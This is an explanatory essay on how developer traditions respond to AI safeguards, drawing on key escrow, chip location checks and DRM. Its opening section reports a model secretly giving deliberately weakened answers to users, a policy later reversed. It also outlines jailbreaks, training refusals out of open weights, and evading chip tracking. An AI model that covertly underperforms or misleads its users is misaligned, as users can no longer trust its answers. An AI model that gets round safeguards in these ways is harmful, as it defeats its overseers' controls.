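# Why technical subcultures resist or adopt AI safety mechanisms

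## Four developer traditions and the AI safeguards they meet

An AI safeguard is any technical, contractual or procedural measure meant to prevent or trace harmful use of an AI system. Examples include a model's training to decline certain requests, a licence clause against surveillance and a hidden marker in generated images. Software developers have much influence over whether safeguards stay in use, because they install them, build on them and sometimes remove them. Uptake is the share of the intended people or projects that keep a safeguard switched on or comply with it. Circumvention means removing, disabling or ignoring a safeguard, or moving to something that lacks it.

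Many of these developers formed their views in older arguments over encryption, copy protection and data collection. Four traditions came out of those arguments: cypherpunks, the free-software and open-source movements, opponents of digital rights management (DRM, technology that limits what a buyer can do with a digital work or device), and privacy advocates.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

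On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safety measures. When a request touched on hacking or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. For requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic had Fable give a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. That wording listed three methods: altering the user's prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), and retraining only a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

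Objections arrived within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected many of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy gave credence to the charge that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. Ready, who runs a small travel app with a ranking model he trained himself, had a more practical worry. If Claude gave him bad advice about the ranking model, he could not tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was insoluble or a hidden rule had limited the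 answer.

Anthropic reversed course by the next day. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one could be narrower and ship sooner with few false alarms (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they do for hacking and biology.

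Anthropic kept the restriction, which its revised *System Card* (2026) justifies by the risk of speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. Willison, a developer, welcomed the visibility but wanted the whole category of refusals removed. In *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, Constantin (2026) observed that Anthropic had built the curbs to keep out Chinese labs, but the strongest backlash came from Western researchers.

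### Where a safeguard runs

Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning that it runs on its provider's servers and users reach it over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) notes that downloading a model gives its user autonomy and privacy, which access through a provider's interface does not guarantee.

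Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has it, and anyone who holds a copy can try to train it away. A server-side control runs on the provider's machines, where users cannot reach it. Fable's classifiers, for example, are separate AI systems that examine requests and stop the main model from responding to the ones they flag. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5 to the public and as Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations, and the difference between them is in these surrounding controls. If Anthropic had published the weights, users could have run the model without the classifiers.

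A user-side control runs on a machine or in code that the user can change. Examples include a filter shipped with an open-weight model and, in practice, refusal training once the user has downloaded the weights. Users of a hosted model can attempt a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, but they cannot edit the model itself.

### Cypherpunks

The cypherpunks were privacy activists who began meeting in California in 1992 and argued, mostly by email, about how encryption could shield individuals from the state. The best-known proposal they opposed was the Clipper chip, a US government plan for encrypted devices whose spare keys officials could obtain. The group's founding text, *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (Hughes, 1993), defines privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively. Hughes expects no government or corporation to grant privacy out of kindness, and concludes that people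 must build it themselves: "Cypherpunks write code." He objects to any regulation of cryptography and predicts that such regulation will fail because "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down".

The things Hughes accepts get less attention. He wants people to be able to prove who they are when they choose to, using cryptographic signatures. He calls privacy part of a social contract that depends on other people's cooperation. He even ranks free speech above privacy, so he would not stop a shop from talking about its customers. Instead, he would have customers tell the shop less.

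Timothy May, the group's most prolific ideologue, went much further. In his *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, first circulated in 1988, he granted that many official fears were valid and that strong encryption would help people trade national secrets and stolen goods, but he thought the change was worth it and in any case unstoppable. This matters for AI because someone who reasons like May has already conceded that a technology has harmful uses, so hearing about them will not change his mind.

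Not all members of the mailing list shared May's views. The list's archive for 1992 to 1998 holds over 98,000 posts from at least a thousand contributors, though about 200 people wrote most of them. A researcher who worked through the archive profiled 40 members, chosen for how much they posted or how important they were. Twenty-six of the 40 had stated their politics on the list, and most of the sample were libertarians; few called themselves anarchists. In 1993, May estimated that half the list was strongly libertarian or anarchist and a fifth was liberal or leftist, with the rest unknown. Phil Karn, an engineer on the list, wrote that the more anarchist ideas made him uncomfortable and that good cryptography would make for good government. Another member thought the only major point of consensus was that cryptography should stay unregulated.

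The profile also suggests that members were older than the picture of a student movement implies, with an average age of nearly 34 among the 22 people whose age the researcher could estimate. Of the 40 people profiled, 35 were technologists and 23 were cryptographers, although an earlier historian had estimated that only a tenth of the whole list wrote code. Both figures could be right, because the sample favours active and prominent members, which also makes it a poor guide to the several hundred subscribers who mostly read. *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022) likewise describes a membership that ranged from anarcho-capitalists to socialists and fits no single political label.

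### Free software and open source

The free-software movement dates from the 1980s, when Richard Stallman launched the GNU Project to write an operating system that its users could study, change and share. The movement's central text, the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, lists four freedoms. The one that matters most for AI safeguards is freedom zero, the freedom to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose", which rules out bans on particular uses. The GNU Project adds that users must not have to communicate with the developer about what they are doing, which also rules out compulsory registration.

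The GNU Project argues that a developer who withholds these freedoms controls the program and, through it, the people who run it. The movement therefore accepts licence conditions that keep users free and rejects those that restrict what they may do, whatever the software's price. Many of its own licences are "copyleft", meaning that anyone who passes on a modified version must grant the same freedoms to the next user.

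Open source is a more business-friendly offshoot of free software. Paris and colleagues explain that its founders adopted the practices of free software but dropped its political tone, and set up the Open Source Initiative in 1998 to maintain a definition and approve licences. Clause 6 of *The Open Source Definition* says that a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. A licensing handbook's chapter on the definition says that abortion-rights activists may not bar their opponents from using the software, and oil companies may not bar environmentalists, however good the motive.

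According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, clause 6 was mainly intended to prevent licences that would trap or exclude business users. The annotations also allow a licence to warn users about export law, but not to include that law in its terms. Developers now cite the clause for a very different purpose, to oppose licences that forbid harmful uses of AI models, such as the Responsible AI Licenses. The Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI kept the requirement that use be allowed for any purpose.

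### Opponents of DRM and advocates of privacy

The closest thing to a founding manifesto for the opposition to DRM is probably Stallman's short story *The Right to Read* (1997), about a student who risks prison if he lends a classmate his computer, because she might read his books on it. In a 2004 talk at Microsoft, the writer Cory Doctorow made the engineering argument that a seller of locked films must also give each customer the key, hidden inside the player, and hope that nobody finds it. People in this tradition object to locks that a device enforces against its own owner, and to laws that punish breaking them, but not to locks as such. Someone who detests copy protection may well encrypt her laptop, since she holds the key, and many critics of DRM pay for their music.

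Ready's complaint that Fable had stopped working for its user without notifying him resembles this one. But Ready does not own the servers Fable runs on, and a principle about owners and their devices has little bearing on a rented service.

Privacy advocacy descends partly from the code of fair information practices that an advisory committee to the US government drew up in 1973. The committee opposed secret record systems and wanted people to be able to see their records and block new uses they had not consented to. A second idea, data minimisation, is that nobody should collect information they don't need. Ramiro and de Queiroz trace this idea through the cryptographer David Chaum, who warned in 1985 of a "dossier society" assembled from everyday purchases, and John Gilmore, who in 1991 imagined a society "where the information was never collected". Advocates generally accept collection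 that a service needs if the collector discloses it, limits its purpose and deletes the data on time.

Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 partly conflicts with these standards. The company keeps all traffic for 30 days to catch attacks that stretch over many requests. It promises not to train models on the data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it on schedule in almost all cases. A privacy advocate would recognise each of those limits, but retention is compulsory, so a customer who does not consent has to use a different model.

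### Shared members and family quarrels

Some people belong to several of these traditions. Gilmore helped to start the cypherpunks and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which litigates and lobbies for digital rights. The traditions have disagreed for just as long. Gilmore wanted to guarantee privacy with "physics and mathematics, not with laws", while the 1973 committee wanted a statute. Freedom zero protects a surveillance firm's right to run free software as fully as a dissident's, and even DRM benefits from it. When the Free Software Foundation revised its main licence in 2007, it still let programmers build copy protection with the licensed code, but it made such locks much weaker. Distributors of the code gave up the right to take legal action against people for breaking the protection, and makers of consumer devices that contained the code generally had to supply whatever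 a buyer needed to install a modified version.

AI safety is partly a branch of this family. In the 1990s the Extropians, technological optimists who hoped for radically longer lives and greater intelligence, ran a mailing list that overlapped with the cypherpunks'. Hal Finney, who worked on the encryption program PGP and later received the first Bitcoin transfer, wrote for both lists. Wei Dai opened his 1998 proposal for digital money, b-money, by declaring his fascination with May's crypto-anarchy, and later did influential work on decision theory at LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky had argued about machine intelligence on the Extropian list before he co-founded, in 2000, what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of superhuman AI. These three careers prove little more than contact between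 the groups, but they make it hard to treat concern about AI as something that outsiders brought to these communities.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tried to address both concerns. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software and defences against pandemics, while avoiding handing control of AI to one company or state. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested a possible emergency measure that Hughes would not have supported, under which industrial AI hardware would run only while it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Consumer devices would be exempt, and the signatures would cover every industrial machine or none, so that the signatories could not single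 anyone out. Cypherpunks might still hate such a switch, even if they admired the cryptography behind it.

### Four questions and three explanations

A person's tradition is therefore a weak predictor of how they will judge a given safeguard. The details of the safeguard are a better predictor, and four questions help identify them. The first set of answers comes from the Fable limit.

1. Who controls the safeguard? Anthropic alone decides what counts as frontier development and can change the rule overnight, as it did.
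2. Whom does it protect? In Anthropic's account, the public, from a faster race among AI developers. Howard and Ball saw a benefit to Anthropic. The user whose request it blocks gains nothing directly.
3. Can the user switch it off? No. The user can only rephrase the request or take it to another model.
4. Does one person's workaround serve everyone? Only for a while, because Anthropic can watch for a known jailbreak and block it. With an open-weight model the answer changes: one person removes the refusals and uploads the result, and everyone else merely downloads it.

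There are three competing explanations for how developers respond to safeguards. The first is norms, meaning beliefs about what a tool should be allowed to do to its user. The second is convenience, because people keep whatever is switched on by default and drop whatever slows them down. The third is commercial interest, which includes revenue, legal liability, and competition with rivals. All three can lead to the same angry post, but they imply different behavior over time. Objections based on norms should persist even when a safeguard causes its critics no inconvenience or financial loss. Complaints about convenience should fade as false alarms become rarer, and commercial resistance should change with prices and contracts.

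Figures from June 2026 help somewhat in telling whether developers objected to inconvenience or to secrecy. Anthropic's visible safeguards triggered in somewhat under 5% of sessions, while the hidden one was expected to affect 0.03% of traffic. These figures measure different things, but the gap is wide, and if only convenience mattered, the visible safeguards should have drawn the stronger objections. They drew milder complaints, such as that of Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic and called them "a little too trigger-happy". This suggests a norm against secret interference.

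This is not a clean test, because 0.03% is an average over all users, and a researcher who trains models for a living would have met the hidden limit far more often. Both sides also had a financial interest, since some of the critics build models of their own and Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing ones. Complaining takes little effort, so a developer who gives up the better model over the principle is stronger evidence of a norm than any number who post about it and keep their subscriptions.

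## Key escrow, from the Clipper chip to controls on AI chips

Developers who object to built-in controls often cite the 1990s fight over key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of an encryption key so that the authorities can access encrypted communications. The US government proposed escrow for telephones in 1993 and had abandoned it by 2000. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, used this history to argue against putting remote controls in its products.

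### How Clipper worked

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls from inside a telephone. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-making, had designed it. AT&T was about to sell a phone scrambler with no key for the government, and officials persuaded the company to use Clipper instead. Nobody had to buy the chip, but the government hoped that its own large orders would make it cheap and common.

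Clipper encrypted speech with a cipher called Skipjack, which used 80-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all would take about a trillion times as many attempts as with the 40-bit ciphers that US companies could then export easily. The NSA kept Skipjack's design secret until 1998. The secrecy stopped other firms from making compatible devices without the escrow, but it also forced outsiders, apart from five invited experts, to take the cipher's strength on trust.

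The escrow had six steps:

1. At the factory, technicians gave each chip a serial number and a secret "unit key". They split the unit key into two parts, each useless alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology kept one part and a division of the Treasury kept the other.
2. When two people began an encrypted call, their phones agreed on a new session key, and Skipjack used it to encrypt the speech.
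3. Each chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key, together with the serial number and a short checksum. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.
4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call unless it was valid.
5. Police with a warrant would record the call, open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
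6. They would send the number and proof of their authority to both agencies and join the two parts that came back. The resulting unit key opened the session key, which opened the conversation.

The unit key was tied to the phone rather than to a single call, so police who had it could also decrypt calls from before the warrant, if someone had recorded them, and calls made after it expired. The government planned for the decryption equipment to delete keys on time, but callers would have had to trust that it did.

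### The weak checksum

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype computer card that used the same escrow system. The checksum enforced escrow, because a chip would not decrypt a call that arrived without a valid field. Blaze found that the checksum was too weak. It was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values, so a user could generate meaningless fields until one passed. Skipjack would then protect the call as usual, but police who opened the field would find nothing they could use.

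Officials replied that the search took far too long for a phone call, and a longer checksum would have made it longer still. The NSA had designed the system in secret and asked the public to trust it, so its credibility suffered when an outsider soon found a basic mistake. Blaze had not broken Skipjack, and his finding did not help anyone listen to other people's calls.

### Petitions, polls and sales

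The cypherpunks gave out stickers that read "Big Brother Inside", a parody of Intel's advertising, but most of the opposition came from outside the group. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, gathered about 47,000 signatures on an electronic petition at a time when few Americans were online. The government received 320 comments on its plan to make the key escrow system a federal standard, nearly all of them hostile, and adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

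A poll that *Time* and CNN commissioned the next month also found opposition to Clipper, and unlike the petition, it sampled the public. Two-thirds of the 1,000 respondents thought the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving police wiretaps. When interviewers told them about Clipper, 80% opposed it. Many had probably never heard of the chip, so their answers may have depended on how the interviewer described it.

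Computer and software companies had a different objection. They expected foreign customers to refuse any product to which the US government held the keys.

The government bought about 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper phones to start the market, but few private customers followed. A scrambler is useful only if the person at the other end has one too, and anybody determined to hide from the police could choose a product without escrow, such as PGP, a free encryption program for computers.

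### The retreat, 1994 to 2000

In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who wanted looser export rules. He offered to look for a kind of escrow that would work in software, use no classified cipher and let private companies hold the keys. From then on the government relied mainly on export licences. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, explains that US law classed encryption as a munition, and that strong products could not be exported without escrow or some other exemption. In 1996 the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a newer name for much the same idea.

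Opponents showed that keys of the permitted lengths could be broken. In 1995 Hal Finney challenged readers of the cypherpunks' mailing list to break a message encrypted with the 40-bit export version of Netscape's browser. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and some larger machines. In 1998 John Gilmore led an Electronic Frontier Foundation project that built a computer for less than $250,000 and used it to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

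By then the government had lost much of its expert support as well. In 1996 a report on cryptography policy from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Vermeer treats the report, known as CRISIS, as the start of the controls' collapse. Court cases over free speech weakened them further, and in 1998 the administration stopped asking for key recovery in return for permission to export 56-bit products. From January 2000, companies could export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

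Vermeer judges that the export controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, although the users who most worried the security agencies could still get it. Some standards kept a weak "export-grade" option for years after the law had changed, and attackers could exploit it. Vermeer links the practice to vulnerabilities made public in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations, so a policy meant to help the police may have made their radios less secure.

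### Why did escrow lose?

Blaze's finding is the easiest to rule out as the main explanation. The flaw he found was embarrassing but fixable, and officials kept proposing new kinds of escrow for another four years.

The phone itself failed because too few people bought it. Clipper was voluntary, so it needed customers, and it offered them nothing they couldn't get from a scrambler without escrow. It is harder to say why people didn't buy it. Some surely objected on principle, but the civilian market for secure phones was small with or without escrow, so low sales alone cannot show that buyers were rejecting government access.

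Foreign competition better explains the end of the export controls. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 cryptographic products made in 35 countries outside the United States. US companies could tell Congress that the controls were losing them business to foreign rivals without keeping encryption from anyone. Vermeer more cautiously finds "some evidence" of significant economic harm.

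Ideology mattered less as a direct cause. The cypherpunks and civil-liberties groups had been making the same case since 1993 with little effect on the export rules, but they supplied the demonstrations, the lawsuits and some of the software that businesses later relied on. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, argues that they won because powerful companies wanted the same thing. Whittaker is president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, so she is not hostile to their cause. As evidence, she notes that companies quickly encrypted online payments, while the big email providers never made PGP a standard feature. If privacy had been the main reason for the victory, email encryption should have spread more widely.

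Vermeer offers another explanation, that the government stopped consulting people. In 1979 the NSA worked with universities on how far it could review cryptography research, and they reached a consensus on legitimate security needs. Businesses later felt shut out of such decisions, and the consensus collapsed. This probably explains the bitterness of the dispute better than its outcome, since consultation would not have made foreign customers want encryption to which the US government held a key.

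### A weakness for everyone

In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze and Gilmore, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They examined what it would take to build police access, leaving aside whether police should have it. The government wanted decrypted text quickly, at any hour and without the user's knowledge. Meeting that demand would require a second route to the text that the user neither needed nor controlled, and that attackers could target.

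A store of spare keys is also a more attractive target than any single user. Thousands of police agencies would send it requests, and the staff would have to tell real requests from fake ones within hours. Escrow also requires someone to keep a copy of each key, which conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of destroying each session's key after use so that a later theft reveals nothing about earlier conversations.

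Most of the same researchers, with several new colleagues, repeated the argument in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after police and intelligence officials renewed their demands. By then they had examples. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Vodafone's Greek network turned on its built-in wiretapping functions and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In a larger case, revealed in 2024, hackers linked to China got into US phone companies and, according to press reports, reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

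Law enforcement has two main replies. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted companies to design openly for court orders, with no secret way in, and he doubted that American engineers had really tried. William Barr, then attorney general, made the better argument in 2019. He said that because no product is perfectly secure, lawful access should be judged by how much risk it adds, and that for consumer devices some added risk may be justified by the crimes that access helps to solve. He noted that companies already guard powerful secrets, such as the keys they use to approve software updates.

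Barr was right that "a weakness for all" describes a risk and does not prove that safe access is impossible. But an access key would be used constantly to answer police requests, while a company uses its update key only a few times a month under close supervision. The benefit of access has also been hard to measure. The FBI said encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones in a year, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. Press reports put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000.

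### Apple's photo scanner

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would inspect photos on the phone before they were uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, without changing encryption. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 photos matched. Its staff would then review the matching photos and report confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

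More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, fearing that a government could order the company to add other images, such as political ones, to the list. Apple promised to refuse such orders, and planned to use only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. Within two weeks a developer had extracted the matching program from an existing version of the iPhone's software, and others had made harmless-looking pictures whose fingerprints matched those of unrelated images. Apple said the final version would differ and a second check on its servers would catch such fakes.

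Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos and backups. It later justified the decision with its critics' arguments that scanning privately stored data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to demands for wider surveillance.

The protest against Apple's plan to scan photos on iPhones is better evidence of a norm than the Clipper sales figures. Other companies had scanned uploads on their own servers for years and met much less protest, although those scans examine every uploaded picture. Apple's version would have revealed less, and users could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos. Critics objected that the search would run on a device its owner had paid for and could later be extended to photos that never left the phone.

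### Finding a smuggled chip

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the rules through resellers in other countries. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check that exported chips are where they should be. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the bill as drafted would accept inspections, statements from companies, or location signals.

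Satellite navigation is a poor fit for the job. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and that an operator could fake them. The usual proposal is to time a message. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, which proves its identity, and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time t sets a maximum distance d:

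d ≤ (c × t) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and dividing by two accounts for the message travelling both ways.

Suppose an exporter reports that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore receives the chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending it a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 6 / 2 = 900 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and Shenzhen is about 2,600, so the chip is in neither. It could still be in Indonesia. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which would cut the limit to 600 kilometres, but a careful regulator would use the higher speed in case a smuggler had a faster link.

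If a slow network makes the reply take 20 milliseconds, the limit rises to 3,000 kilometres. That includes Shenzhen, so the test cannot rule out Shenzhen even if the chip has never left Johor. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. A cheat can only add delay, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot appear to be close to Singapore.

There are still ways around the check. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to respond in place of a chip in China. They propose recognising each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware, a method that identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the network, and the regulator then learns only that it has stopped responding.

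CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends timing checks backed by physical inspections. It predicts that these would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls real-time tracking unworkable at scale, because chips sit inside servers, which are themselves inside layers of other infrastructure. This objection is stronger against tracking every chip continuously than against checking occasionally whether a chip could be in China.

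### Nvidia invokes Clipper

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation. Nvidia denied having any backdoors.

Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post calls Clipper a "policy and technical failure" and argues that a remote shut-off would give hackers a single point to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the company published the post in English and Chinese while Beijing was asking about tracking and Congress was considering a law to require it. Nvidia had much the same problem as the software companies of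 the 1990s, which could not sell foreigners software to which the US government held a key.

Nvidia's post is imprecise on one historical point. It describes flaws in Clipper that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software", but the flaw Blaze found let users escape government access and did not expose them to attackers. Nvidia would have had a stronger argument if it had cited the 1997 report on key recovery, whose warning about concentrated targets applies directly to a remote shut-off.

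Nvidia also left itself an exception for monitoring software that customers run knowingly and by choice. Its post distinguishes "optional software features, controlled by the user" from hardware backdoors. In December 2025 the company announced optional monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which can show where a customer's chips are.

### The position in December 2026

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from Bill Huizenga's office. The same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's technical staff saying privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied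 his account, according to Newsroom America.

Nvidia changed its public position on 30 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips must now use Fleet Intelligence, which was previously optional for them. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and supplies records for US government audits.

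Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That day Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but as of 5 December it had not.

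*The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign document supporting the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area.) The clause does not ban kill switches, although the document claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them.

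### How far the comparison holds

A location check gives the landmark a chip's identity and maximum possible distance, but nothing about the data the chip is processing. Someone who broke into the landmark could find out roughly where chips are, or send investigators after the wrong company, but could not read a customer's files. The main argument of the 1997 and 2015 reports is therefore a weak objection to location checks by themselves.

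This objection is much stronger against remote disabling, because whoever stole the shut-off key could stop a great many computers at once. Nvidia lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its processors. Some supporters of tracking have considered adding remote controls of this kind. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the timing method, suggests that regulators could eventually lock or slow down chips in forbidden places.

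Chips are also easier to control than software. Vermeer argues that governments have had far more success controlling physical goods than things people can copy. One person could post PGP online for the whole world, but each smuggled chip has to cross a border, and extracting the key from one chip does not unlock others unless the method is cheap to repeat. Renting chips abroad is an easier way around the controls. A chip in Malaysia passes every location test even when a Chinese company is using it over the internet, which is why one of the other bills addresses remote access.

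The comparison is strongest on the commercial side. Nvidia opposed tracking when it hoped to sell the H20 in China. By late 2026 it was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, and it faced angry committees in Congress. Faisal nevertheless reports $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the latest quarter. Nvidia then imposed tracking on foreign cloud firms itself. Its 2025 post had relied partly on the customer's consent, and Nvidia gave up most of that principle by making consent a condition of doing business. It can still say that it only ever objected to hardware controls and that Fleet Intelligence is software. CSET sees a conflict of interest here and wants an independent body to run the landmark servers.

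Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. To enforce that on the chip itself, the government would need a way to stop unlicensed chips from running, and someone other than the owner would have to hold the key.

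## Copy protection on discs, music, games and web video

Cory Doctorow argued in his talk at Microsoft that, with copy protection, a device's owner already has the key. This differs from the Clipper chip, which would have given the government a spare key to other people's devices.

Encryption normally lets two people keep a message secret from a third. When a studio sells an encrypted film, the customer is both the person who should see it and the person the studio fears will copy it. Her player must decrypt the film to show it, so the key and the method for using it have to be somewhere in the machine. The manufacturer can scatter the key, disguise the code around it or put both in a special chip. These measures slow down a search for the key, but the customer owns the player, has no deadline, and can buy another if she ruins the first. Even if nobody found the key, someone could still copy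 the film by recording the screen.

### DVDs and DeCSS

Film studios did not want to sell digital films until they had a way to prevent copying. The US federal appeals court decision *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2d Cir. 2001) describes the system they chose, the Content Scramble System (CSS), which engineers from the electronics and computer industries developed in 1996. The studios encrypted each disc and supplied "player keys" to licensed manufacturers, who paid a fee and promised to keep the keys secret. A licensed player would show the film but not let the viewer copy it. The first discs went on sale in 1997.

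In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to recover the keys from a licensed DVD player for Windows. He then wrote DeCSS, which removed a DVD's encryption and left an ordinary video file. The court record suggests he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. Norwegian courts acquitted him twice in 2003.

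Hundreds of websites began offering DeCSS in late 1999. The studios sent letters demanding that they remove it, and some refused. In January 2000 eight studios sued over a copy that Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted with an article about the program. The trial judge ordered Corley to take it down and to stop knowingly linking to copies elsewhere.

Corley appealed, arguing that computer code is speech. The appeal judges agreed that it can be, since programmers read code and learn from it. But code also makes a computer do things, and they held that Congress could regulate that function. They compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and upheld the order. Opponents of the ruling thought the line between speech and function was absurd. Some had tried to blur it by printing the code on T-shirts, and the programmer Seth Schoen had rewritten it as a long series of haiku.

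Copy protection that any determined individual can bypass may still restrict every organisation with a legal department. CSS failed to keep films off the internet, but it continued to limit what companies could distribute. In 2008 RealNetworks, a US software firm, released a program that copied DVDs to a hard drive and locked the copies. The studios sued, and in 2009 a judge halted sales, although free programs for copying DVDs had been online for ten years. Many versions of Linux still leave DVD decryption out of the standard installation for legal reasons, and users add it themselves.

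### The darknet argument

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers explained why a single break can be enough to defeat a protection. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people pass copies around, from friends swapping discs to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some fraction of users will be able to copy anything that sells widely, that people will copy things if they can and find it interesting, and that fast connections link those people.

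Suppose a million people want a film and 1 in 10,000 of them can remove its protection. That makes

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 people.

If only 100 people in a million can break a copy protection scheme and they keep their copies to themselves, the protection still stops the other 999,900. Once one of them shares a copy, everyone else can have it without any skill.

Making the protection ten times harder to remove helps very little, because it only cuts the number of people who can do it from 100 to ten, and one is enough. For an even chance that nobody in the million succeeds, the protection would have to stop all but about 1 person in 1.4 million.

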